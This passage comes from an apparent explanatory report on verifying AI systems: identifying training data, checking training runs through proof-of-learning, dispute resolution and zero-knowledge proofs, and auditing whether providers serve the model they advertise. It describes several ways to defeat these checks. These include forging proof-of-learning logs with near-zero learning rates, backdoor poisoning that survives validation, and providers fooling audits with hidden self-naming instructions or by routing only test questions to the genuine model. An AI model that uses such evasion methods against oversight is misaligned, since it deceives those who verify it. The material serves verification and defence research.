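Outsiders can also look for evidence without any record from the developer. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares suspect texts with texts the model has definitely never seen, to judge which show unusually strong signs of having been in the training data. It then selects a set of probable training texts while limiting the expected share of mistakes. With a limit of 5 per cent, up to five of every hundred selected texts might be wrong on average. A publisher could use such a list in a lawsuit even if the developer had left all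 the publisher's books off the ledger.

### Permanent records and the right to delete

Contributors may later want to withdraw their data, and European law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. Most designs avoid a conflict with the permanent ledger by storing the files elsewhere and recording only their hashes on it.

Merkle trees suit this arrangement. In the earlier example, the developer could delete document C and keep $h_C$, and the owners of A, B and D could still prove that their documents were in the set. But nobody could examine C any more, so an auditor would have to accept that entry on trust. If many contributors withdrew, the root would still be valid, but auditors could no longer examine much of the data it covers.

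A bare hash can also reveal personal data such as a telephone number, since a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and find the match. The secret random number in a commitment prevents this. If that number is destroyed along with the file, the remaining hash is practically useless for recovering the data.

Other details on the ledger may be harder to hide. Vana links each contribution to its owner's account and can publish the score. Anyone who learns who owns an account may be able to see that the person contributed to a pool of health data, even after the data has been deleted. Deleting the data also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

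Buyers create a different privacy problem. Lui and colleagues point out that someone who has paid to open a dataset can pass it to others without sharing any money with the people who supplied it. An access token controls only the official copy. A dishonest buyer could change a few words and register the result as a new dataset, whose Merkle root would look unrelated to the original's.

Vana keeps data encrypted and lets approved users query it inside trusted hardware. This makes resale harder, but it also prevents the public from reading the data. A network that protects its contributors this way may be no easier to inspect than a company that keeps its data secret.

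Zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check some facts about data they cannot read. In *ZKPROV* (2025), an authority such as a hospital approves a dataset, and the model's operator attaches a proof to each answer, linking the answer to that dataset. The user sees neither the patients' records nor the model's parameters. *ZKPROV* focuses on fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, so a user may still know nothing about the much larger dataset used to train the original model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would attach a source and licence to each document in a Merkle tree and prove facts about these labels without revealing the document. Such a proof can show that every document has a licence label, but somebody still has to check that the labels are true.

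## Whether outsiders can check a training run

The obvious way to check a training run is to repeat it, but repeating the run for Marin's large model would occupy 768 chips for about eighty days. Researchers have proposed four less demanding methods. A verifier can recompute parts of the run, compare the work of two trainers who did the same job, check a cryptographic proof, or test the quality of the result.

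A decentralised network pays strangers to train a model, so it needs to check that they did the work. A company that trains its own model has little reason to fake the work, but it might misdescribe the training, for example by leaving pirated books off its list of data.

### Recomputing parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a trainer keep a log from which someone else can repeat any stretch of the training. The method has five steps:

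1. The trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. For every update, it also records which examples it used, a hash of them, and settings such as the learning rate.
2. The trainer encrypts the log so that only a chosen verifier can read it, and signs it. Publishing the signature on a ledger fixes the date.
3. The verifier runs a statistical test to see whether the starting parameters were random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a log of its own. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim to have had a lucky start.
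4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one, and measures how far its own result is from the checkpoint in the log.
5. If the distance is within a set tolerance, the stretch passes.

The tolerance is necessary because chips and software introduce small random differences that build up during training. Jia and colleagues measured these differences on two small image classifiers. When they repeated a whole run of the smaller one with the same starting parameters and the same data in the same order, the final weights differed from the original's by about 96 per cent of the distance between two separately trained models. After a single update, the difference was only about 0.1 per cent of that distance. Even a full rerun might therefore fail to confirm an honest developer's weights, but short stretches of training are much easier to compare.

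Checking a training run in short stretches requires many checkpoints. Jia and colleagues found that saving one per pass through the data was enough, and many developers of small models already do this. Large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so their developers would have to save checkpoints far more often than once per pass.

The verifier saves effort by repeating only a random sample of the stretches. If 1 per cent of the stretches are fake, 100 random checks have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one fake, and 300 have about a 95 per cent chance. In a run with 10,000 stretches, 300 checks would take 3 per cent of the original computation. The trainer must commit to the log before the verifier chooses which stretches to check. Otherwise, the trainer could fake only the stretches that nobody will check.

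These odds also assume that the verifier recognises every fake it repeats. If it recognises only half, 100 checks succeed about 39 per cent of the time and 300 about 78 per cent, and if it recognises none, more checks do not help.

### Forging a training log

A year later, all seven inventors of proof-of-learning and one other researcher published a way to defeat it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who has only a finished model can fabricate a training history for it with almost no computation.

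The forger picks random starting parameters, draws a straight line from them to the finished model, and uses points along the line as checkpoints. The forger then logs a learning rate of almost zero. When the verifier repeats a stretch at that rate, the parameters barely move. The next forged checkpoint is slightly further along the line, but the gap is smaller than the tolerance, so the stretch passes. In the experiments, the forged logs passed even though the verifier checked every update.

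The data has almost no effect at such a low learning rate, so the forger can list any data. A thief could use this trick to claim someone else's model, and a developer could use it to give its own model a false history that lists only licensed books. An attentive auditor might question a learning rate near zero, but the automatic check accepts it.

Another attack exploits a shortcut in the original method. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the assumption that a forgery will contain sudden jumps. Fang and colleagues made five large, genuine updates in each pass and faked the rest, and the verifier chose the five genuine ones every time. If the verifier chose updates at random, the forger could not control which ones it checked.

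Suppose the tolerance is 0.008 and a forged log shows the parameters moving by 0.002. When the verifier repeats the training, they barely move. The difference is about 0.002, so the forgery passes. Fang and colleagues suggest also requiring the difference to be smaller than both movements. The forgery then fails, while an honest stretch of training that moved the parameters by 0.5 and differs by 0.003 still passes. This rule stopped every attack known at the time, but the researchers could not prove that it would stop future attacks, because that would require answers to open questions about how neural networks learn.

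Later designs set the tolerance or the randomness more carefully. In *PoTS* (2025), which looks for backdoors in language models, the auditor first trains several times with different randomness to see how much honest results vary. *SEDULity* (2025), a design for blockchains, derives the randomness in training from the miner's identity and the previous block. If a miner copies someone else's model, the copied updates don't match the randomness the copier should have used.

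*Training Witnesses* avoids the tolerance by having the software replay each update exactly. It also makes it harder to slip in changes between checks. Hashing all the parameters after every update would be slow, so the system combines them into a much smaller set of numbers and hashes those. The paper proves that a change which leaves these numbers the same almost certainly alters many parameters, so an edit to just a few would almost certainly be detected. The hash at the end of each update must also match the one at the start of the next. Anyone can check the finished certificate with little computation, although the practical version still relies on the scrambled program described earlier.

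A log that passes an approximate check is evidence that the training could have happened as described, but it does not rule out other ways the training could have happened. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different checkpoints could fall within the check's tolerance.

### Narrowing a dispute to one calculation

A customer who pays for training can give the same job to two providers and compare the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for deciding which result is right when they differ, without repeating the whole job. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, a company building a decentralised network for AI computing.

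Suppose two trainers each run 8,000 updates from the same starting point and end with different models. A referee, who may be the customer, settles the dispute as follows:

1. Each trainer sends the hashes of 20 checkpoints, which are 400 updates apart. The referee finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both trainers repeat the 400 updates before that point and send a hash after every 20. The referee again finds the first difference.
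3. Both repeat those 20 updates and send a hash after each one, which identifies the single update where they parted.
4. An update consists of many operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The trainers send hashes of what went into and came out of each operation. The referee looks for the first one where the inputs match but the outputs do not.
5. The referee performs that operation and rejects any trainer whose answer is wrong.

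The trainers repeat about 5 per cent of the job, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes. A smart contract could also act as the referee.

One honest trainer is enough for the correct result to be accepted, however many others cheat. But if all the trainers submit the same false result, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. This could happen if one person controlled all the accounts. The guarantee therefore depends on the trainers being independent.

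The method also requires each trainer to have the whole training job, and the referee to have the model's design, starting parameters and training data. This openness suits a network that trains on public data. A company with secret data would have to show it to a second trainer and pay for the training twice.

### Why honest machines disagree

Two honest trainers can get different results because computers round numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but the order still matters. They split long sums into parts that they calculate at the same time, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

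A difference in the last digit changes a hash completely, so Verde would flag honest trainers as cheating if they used different chips. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a set of reproducible versions of the usual operations, which add numbers in the same order on every supported chip. Running or training a Llama model with a billion parameters took about 60 per cent longer with RepOps on one type of Nvidia chip. Two trainers using RepOps would therefore together need about 3.2 times the computing time of a single ordinary run.

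Making a run repeatable slows training less when everyone uses the same type of chip and the same software. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, puts the extra time at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight Nvidia chips. But developers of larger models often split single layers across several chips, and current software can make that arrangement repeatable only by cutting communication speed between the chips by 64 to 89 per cent.

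Exact repetition is worth some overhead because it removes the tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning. It is harder to achieve in an open network because participants use whatever hardware they own.

### Proving that training was correct

A zero-knowledge proof needs neither a second trainer nor a verifier with powerful chips. Making the proof is the hard part.

The largest example that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found is a model with 13 billion parameters, for which a system called VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single update. The update used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Proofs of training that changes all the parameters have been produced only for much smaller models. Arun and colleagues cite one that took about 15 minutes for a single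 update of a model with 125 million parameters.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate that proving a training run at the scale of the leading models would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving one second of training would take the same machines almost six days.

Existing proofs also cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. They rely on exact arithmetic, so the developer first has to convert the model's numbers to a format without the chips' rounding. This may not matter much for checking an answer, but someone verifying a training run wants to know what happened on the machines.

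Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe a different design could avoid both problems. Before training, the developer would commit to the data, the starting parameters and the model's design. During training, it would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while the auditor's device recorded hashes of the traffic between machines. The auditor would then choose updates at random, and the developer would repeat the calculation for each one on ordinary chips and prove only that the results fit the commitments and the recorded traffic. Without the traffic record, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for training that never took place.

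The researchers estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million budget. The estimate leaves out the cost of making the proofs. A copy of such a model is about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 versions would require about 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

Nobody has built the system yet. Its designers expect a working demonstration to take about three years, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as Marin's large model.

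Narrow claims about a training run are easier to prove than claims about the whole run. In *ZORRO* (2025), participants take turns training a shared model and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they correctly ran a filter meant to reject poisoned versions. A participant cannot falsify the filter's risk scores or keep a version that the filter should have rejected. The proof does not show how anyone trained the model, so its value depends on how well the filter works.

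### Scoring the result instead of the work

Networks that lack the resources for these checks often pay for results instead. In Bittensor, Yuma consensus divides the rewards using validators' scores, weighted by stake. It reduces scores that are much higher than those supported by validators holding most of the stake.

Templar, a Bittensor subnet that trains language models, scores miners' updates with a scheme called Gauntlet. A validator measures the model's loss on some text, applies a miner's update and measures the loss again. The more the loss falls, the better the score. Gauntlet also compares the improvement on the text assigned to that miner with the improvement on other text. This gives indirect evidence that the miner trained on its own share, but it can't show what else the miner used.

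The scores depend on who gives them. *AIArena* averages validators' scores in proportion to their stakes, and pays validators more when their scores are closer to that average. Suppose one validator holds 60 per cent of the stake and gives a model 0.9, while two others hold 30 and 10 per cent and both give it 0.6. The weighted average is 0.78. The two smaller validators' scores are further from it than the large validator's, so they lose reward even if they are right.

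Scoring models takes little enough computation to be done on a large scale. During a seven-month trial on a test blockchain, AIArena received 18,926 training submissions and about 2.2 million validation submissions, or nearly 118 for each training submission. It scored models first on one dataset and then on another, so that miners could not just prepare for a known test. Validators could then challenge a model they thought was stolen. Miners had to provide evidence of training, such as a proof-of-learning log, only if they were challenged, and a miner who failed to do so lost the reward to the challenger.

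A good score shows that an update improves the model's performance on the test, but not how the miner produced the update. The miner might have used pirated books, a stolen model or a shortcut that happened to work. The score may be enough if the only goal is a better model, but it is of little use to an author who wants to know whether a miner trained on their books.

### Poisoned updates and stolen work

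An update can also improve the score while hiding something harmful. In the backdoor experiment by Lui and colleagues, described earlier, the poisoned classifier stayed accurate on clean pictures, so a validator testing only those would have approved it. Recomputing the training would not expose the backdoor either if the miner had declared the poisoned pictures as its data, because the result would match the miner's.

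Lui and colleagues list defences against poisoned updates, including ways of combining updates that limit any one participant's influence, searches for unusual updates, and loss of stake. They did not test these defences. Their experiments covered poisoned data, stolen work and the copying of finished models.

Besides the defence that limits each example's influence, two others were tested against poisoned pictures. After a filter removed the most suspicious 1 per cent of the data, the attack still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time. Training on blends of pictures kept the model accurate, but the attack still succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time. These results give little reason to trust an open network to screen data from strangers.

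The experiment on stolen work is more directly about checking training. A dishonest participant submitted someone else's LoRA adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters. All four defences detected the theft:

| Defence | Time to set up and run | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark hidden in the adapter | 893 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| Committing to the adapter before revealing it | 6,247 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
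| Proof-of-learning | 4,498 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 0.18 seconds | 0.092 seconds |

Only the watermark made the adapter noticeably worse. Zero-knowledge proofs were fast here because they proved only a property of the adapter. Proving the training itself would probably have taken far longer, since VeriLoRA took 250 seconds for a single update. The proof-of-learning check took a hundredth of a second, which is too short to retrain even a small part of such a model, so the test is weak evidence about whether recomputation would catch a careful forger.

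In the last experiment, attackers sent 500 queries to an image classifier and used its outputs to train a copy. The original was about 85 per cent accurate. Without a defence, the copy was only 15 per cent accurate, while guessing among the ten types of clothing would give 10 per cent. With defences, the copy's accuracy ranged from 13 to 20 per cent. The differences between defences are not very informative, because the attack hardly worked without one.

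### What data centres can verify now

Methods for checking data centres are more advanced for running models than for training them. *AViD Workshop 2026* includes a proposal from Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organisation, that would not require new hardware. A verifier would challenge the machines to prove what is in their memory, or that they have erased it, and use the responses to help work out what the machines are doing.

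*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check work after it is done. Devices on the network record commitments to the data that passes between machines, and the data centre's owner keeps the full records. The verifier can later demand a random sample of these records. The owner enters the sample into a secure environment, which recomputes the work and releases only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand. Physical monitoring guards against tampering. The design relies on repeated calculations and cross-checks for now, but zero-knowledge proofs would replace them if they became practical.

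A reply in the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests verifying inference first. Until checks on training are ready, verifiers would have to audit the finished models. Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities, but it reveals little about how the developer produced them.

The first practical trials are small. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to equip two servers, with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, to test claims about where the computing takes place, whether the chips' activity matches the declared job, and which model is loaded. Independent attackers would try to defeat the checks and publish what they found. The check on the declared job could eventually help to verify training, but the testbed would have only 16 chips, while Marin used 768.

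Purpose-built verification chips would take longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would be six to ten years before regulators could use them, and point out that a few manufacturers would control the designs.

### What the public would learn

Participants in a network usually want to know whether to pay for another participant's work or build on it. Members of the public are more likely to ask what went into the finished model, and they often lack the files needed to find out.

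| Method | What another participant could learn | What a member of the public could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing parts of the run | Whether a miner's log matches the stretches that someone repeated | Usually just the verdict, because only the chosen verifier can read the log |
| Dispute resolution | Which of two conflicting results is wrong | That the trainers ran the stated job correctly, provided one of them was honest |
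| Zero-knowledge proof | That an update followed the committed procedure | The same, but not what the secret data contained |
| Scoring by validators | Whether an update is worth paying for | How validators rated the update, but little about how the miner made it |

A decentralised network has the clearest advantage in dispute resolution, because it already has independent trainers who can check one another. A single company can use recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs without sharing control.

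Publishing the data, code and checkpoints can matter more than either, because anyone with enough chips can then repeat part of the training without asking permission. Most people lack the chips, but they can choose which researchers' findings to believe, and researchers can check one another's work. With a closed model, the developer would have to give a regulator, court or auditor the key to its log. A novelist who wanted to know whether the model was trained on her book would then depend on that body to check for the right book and report the result honestly.

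## Whether users can check which model answered them

A company could prove how it trained a model and still answer its customers with a different one. Smaller models and compressed copies of the right model are cheaper to run, so a provider saves money by swapping one in. Researchers have checked for such swaps by buying answers from commercial services and comparing them with the advertised model's.

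### What audits have found

The clearest evidence concerns companies that host other developers' open-weight models. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 paid services from nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes these models' weights, so the researchers could run the genuine versions themselves. In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 services gave answers that differed detectably from the genuine model's.

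A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two honest replies to the same prompt will differ. The researchers therefore compared whole collections of replies. For one of their tests, they asked each service to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia, ten times each, and did the same with the genuine model. They scored the similarity of two replies by the share of positions at which both had the same character, and combined the averages:

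$$D = \bar{s}_{PP} + \bar{s}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{s}_{PQ}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two of the genuine model's replies to the same prompt, $\bar{s}_{QQ}$ is the same average for the service, and $\bar{s}_{PQ}$ is the average when one reply comes from each. If the service runs the genuine model, all three averages should be about equal and $D$ should be close to zero. If replies from the same source match at 24 per cent of positions but replies from different sources match at 18 per cent, $D$ is 0.24 + 0.24 − 0.36, or 0.12. The researchers also calculated $D$ for pairs of collections that both came from the genuine model, which showed how large it could become by chance.

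Each test cost less than a dollar. In trials where the researchers had altered the model, the test typically had about a 77 per cent chance of detecting the change with ten replies per prompt. It almost always detected a model from a different family, but it detected a swap between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75 per cent of the time.

A failed test does not prove fraud. The provider may have compressed the model, most commonly by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits and may barely change the answers. It might also have added a hidden watermark to its text or made a programming mistake. Customers would still want to know, and only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the genuine one as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.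 Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the audited companies, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says no provider saw the results before publication.

Resellers of closed models give more cause for concern. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not offer them. (An API is a connection through which one program sends requests to another.) The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services.

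Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of the models sold by three popular resellers. Eleven failed a check that compares a model's style of answering with a database of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official version. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the three resellers. Scientists who relied on these resellers may have published findings about a model they never used. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is only probable and does not show the seller's intentions. A reseller could also change its model after passing the check.

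These audits show that hosts and resellers sometimes serve something other than what they advertise, but not whether leading developers do the same with their own closed models. Outsiders do not have the weights of those models, so they have no independent version to compare with the official service.

### Why reading the answers is not enough

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, acted as a dishonest provider and tried to evade the usual tests. One test is to ask the model its name. A provider can easily defeat this by adding a hidden instruction that tells the model to call itself Llama, and most of the models tested usually complied.

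Compression was hard to detect from text alone. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the replies of four models from those of their compressed versions, and the classifiers were right 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same technique had told entirely different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Test scores were also of little help. On one standard exam, the large Llama 3 model scored 78.2 per cent and its compressed version 77.8 per cent.

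A provider can also cheat selectively. It might recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or it might use a substitute model for only some of its answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced one answer in five with one from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance.

Auditors cannot solve this by requiring identical replies. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random word choice switched off, and no service's replies exactly matched those from the researchers' own copy of the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the same model's replies can vary in this way even on a user's own machine. Rounding differences complicate these checks, as they do checks on training.

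Log probabilities, which record how likely each word was under the model, gave a much stronger signal. An auditor with the genuine weights can compute them independently, compare them with the service's, and may notice even slight compression of the model. But the provider decides whether to supply them. In March 2025, four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed, including Anthropic's, supplied none.

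Newer audits try to distinguish model swaps from harmless changes in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78 per cent of real substitutions and only 8 per cent of cases where the provider had slightly changed how randomly the model chose its words. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases where the same model had switched between low and high reasoning effort. Many services now let users or software adjust this setting, so a customer who relied on the audit could easily accuse an honest provider of swapping models.

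### How a provider could prove an answer

A provider that wanted to settle the matter could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. The process has four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It runs the model on the customer's prompt and records the intermediate results.
3. It produces a proof that every calculation followed the model's published design and used the committed weights.
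4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply, without seeing the weights.

The method is useful only if checking takes far less work than running the model. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check a product without calculating it again. Suppose a provider multiplies $A$ by $B$ and reports the answer $C$:

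$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks a random column of numbers, say 1 and 2. Multiplying $B$ by this column gives 17 and 23, and multiplying $A$ by the result gives 63 and 143. If $C$ is right, multiplying it by the original column must also give 63 and 143, and it does. If the provider had reported 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 145.

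The check saves no work on matrices this small, but it does on large ones. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes three million. A wrong answer will almost certainly fail, as long as the checker draws the random numbers from a large range and the provider cannot predict them. Modern proofs achieve this without the two sides exchanging messages back and forth. The provider must calculate the "random" numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, so it cannot choose ones that would let a wrong answer pass.

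A real proof has to do more than this, because the customer cannot see $A$ and so cannot multiply by it. The provider runs a more elaborate version of the check and proves that the hidden numbers satisfy it.

Other steps in the model are not multiplications, such as rounding numbers, discarding some negative values and converting scores into probabilities. These steps are a large part of why proofs have been slow. One common approach is to publish a table of each step's permitted inputs and outputs, and to prove that every input-output pair in the calculation appears in the table.

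Some proof systems begin with a secret random value that whoever creates it must destroy, since anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a design that avoids this step and builds one large proof from many smaller ones.

### From an image classifier to a large language model

In 2024, Gao and colleagues dismissed proofs as too slow for large language models. They cited a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

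Proofs then improved quickly. zkGPT, from 2025, worked on language models about the size of GPT-2, and NanoZK proved each layer of a model separately. DeepProve, in 2026, covered every token of a reply, while many earlier systems had handled only part of the calculation. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reported 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters on one processor core but did not describe the measurement method.

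The same article covers Attestable, a company that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026 and said it had made such proofs practical. Its system could handle 16,000 tokens of text at a time. Attestable described its speed measurements as early results from a single chip.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that its researchers built with others at the universities EPFL and MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), users might need it because a company that passes on their requests could secretly choose a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the replies before they reach the user.

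The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick has a "mixture of experts" design, in which many layers contain 128 blocks, called experts, and a router picks one of them for each token. As a result, only about 17 billion parameters are active at a time. FlashProve saves work by proving only the calculations that took place, along with the router's choice. Without proof of the router's choice, a provider could send every token to whichever expert was most convenient.

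The improvement over the previous attempt is large. According to 孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese summary of the technical report, an earlier open-source system called VerInf had also produced proofs for Maverick:

| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Text covered | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to make one proof | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 |
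| Size of proof | 93.6 gigabytes | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check it | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

VerInf ran on a desktop computer and FlashProve on an H100, a data-centre chip, and their tasks differed somewhat, so the table overstates or understates the progress by an unknown amount. Even so, a customer can run a 17-second check on an ordinary processor, while few would spend most of a day checking one answer.

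Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one commitment covers about 16 million requests and that each customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte file once. The proof hides the weights and which experts ran, but not the model's overall design, which some companies also keep secret.

### What one FlashProve proof covers

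FlashProve processed about 110 tokens per second on one H100, working in batches of 24. This figure counts all the text in each request, most of which may be the customer's prompt. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token of the reply. A provider could pass that check by using the genuine model for the first token and a cheaper model for the rest.

The team also ran a test in which the proof checked every token of the reply. This did not take measurably longer, and the rate was about 39 reply tokens per second. A customer would need this kind of proof to know that the advertised model wrote the whole answer.

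Proving also takes far more computing than answering. Measured per chip, it used 72 times as much processor time as standard serving software, and 94 times as much when that software was at its busiest. Sun explains that the comparison was with "prefill", the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing a reply is slower because the model produces one token at a time, so for requests with long replies, proving probably takes less than 72 times the total processor time of serving.

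FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, for the prompt and reply together, so a customer could not use it on a long report or a day's work by a software agent. The largest K2-Horizon model can process 500 times as much.

Another limit is that the proofs need exact calculations. The team therefore converted a compressed version of Maverick to whole numbers. Companies usually serve models in other formats, which round differently. When two words have almost equal scores, the served model might choose one and the whole-number version the other, and an honest provider would fail the check. The provider could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, if customers accepted any loss of quality.

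The test also assumed that the model always picks the word with the highest score, but commercial services often choose with some randomness. To prove such a reply, the provider would have to fix its random numbers in advance, because otherwise it could generate many replies and present the one it preferred as the model's first attempt.

Errors in the software are another possible weakness. Claude helped to build FlashProve. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote proofs of the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). The release includes a slow checking program covered by these guarantees and a fast one for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test. Pogorelec adds that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean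 version and the running code all describe the same system.

The program that makes the proofs has no such guarantees. A mistake in it should not let a false answer through, because the customer's program would reject the proof, but it might reveal something about the weights. Developers of closed models may care more about that risk than their customers do.

### Proving one answer in a hundred

Few companies would pay 70 times the price of an answer to prove which model produced it. But it may be enough to prove a few answers chosen at random, because a provider that doesn't know in advance which ones it will have to prove risks being caught whenever it substitutes another model.

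If a provider serves 100 answers at a cost of one unit each, proving all of them would cost another 7,000 to 9,500 units. Proving just one would cost 70 to 95 units, which would still raise the provider's bill by 70 to 95%. To keep the overhead to 10% of the serving cost, the provider could prove only about one answer in 700 to 950.

The saving depends on several conditions:

- As with a training log, the provider must commit to every prompt and reply before anyone chooses which to check.
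- The customer or a public source of random numbers must make the choice, so that the provider can neither predict nor influence it.
- The provider must keep complete records until then, and a missing proof must count as a failed one. It could otherwise claim to have lost the awkward records.
- The provider must prove answers in batches. FlashProve takes about six times as long per answer when it handles them singly.
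- The penalty for failure must exceed what the provider would save by swapping about 100 answers.

Random checks work best against providers that cheat repeatedly. If a provider swaps one answer in ten, a customer who buys 1,000 answers will receive about 100 swapped ones. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being checked, so the chance of catching at least one is about 63 per cent. For a customer who buys 10,000 answers, detection is almost certain. This is considerably better than statistically testing the answers' text, a method that failed when only one answer in five was swapped.

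A single swapped answer would go undetected 99 times out of 100, which is poor protection for a patient who asks one question about a medicine. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has replied, so the patient could request a proof of that answer, and perhaps pay for it. The proof would take a minute or more to arrive, and by then the patient might already have acted on a false answer.

### Other ways to check an answer

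Trusted hardware slows the model much less, and the customer can check the chip's signed statement before sending a question. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters running on one H100. With 64 requests at once, the protected chip produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of less than 3 per cent. With one request at a time, it lost about 15 per cent. The result for 64 requests matters more to a company, which rarely serves one customer at a time.

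That was a small model on one chip, and in May 2026 trusted hardware generally could not yet handle the largest models, which run across many chips. A signed hash is also useful only if customers can find out what the program with that hash does, so Cai and colleagues recommend that providers serve models with open-source software.

Schemes such as ORA's are called "optimistic" because they accept an answer unless someone challenges it within a set period. An unchallenged answer requires almost no extra computation. But if everybody leaves the checking to others, false answers will be accepted, so the scheme needs at least one honest participant who has the weights and a reason to rerun the model. Customers must also wait for the dispute period to end before they can rely on an answer. That delay is workable for a contract that pays out based on the answer, but too long for a person chatting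 with an assistant.

Two further methods use activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates while producing an answer. With TOPLOC, the provider sends a compact fingerprint of some of these numbers along with the reply. A checker who has the weights runs the finished text through the model and sees whether the numbers roughly match. This is faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the words at once. SVIP trains a small additional network to recognise the right model's activations, so the customer does not have to run the large model. Both methods allow for some error, and neither gives the mathematical guarantee of a zero-knowledge proof. A provider who learned to imitate the expected numbers with less computation could pass.

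Ritual, one of the decentralised projects described earlier, has explored a method based on privacy techniques that run a model on a prompt the provider cannot read. One technique splits the prompt among several computers that calculate the answer jointly, and another performs the whole calculation on encrypted data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on these techniques to verify the answer as well. A provider who cannot read a request also cannot tell a hidden test from a real question, and so cannot treat the two differently. The check adds little computation for someone already using these techniques, but the techniques themselves add considerable overhead.

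| Method | Extra cost | When the customer knows | What the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | 72 to 94 times the processor time of reading the same text, for FlashProve | A minute or more after the answer | The cryptography and the checking program |
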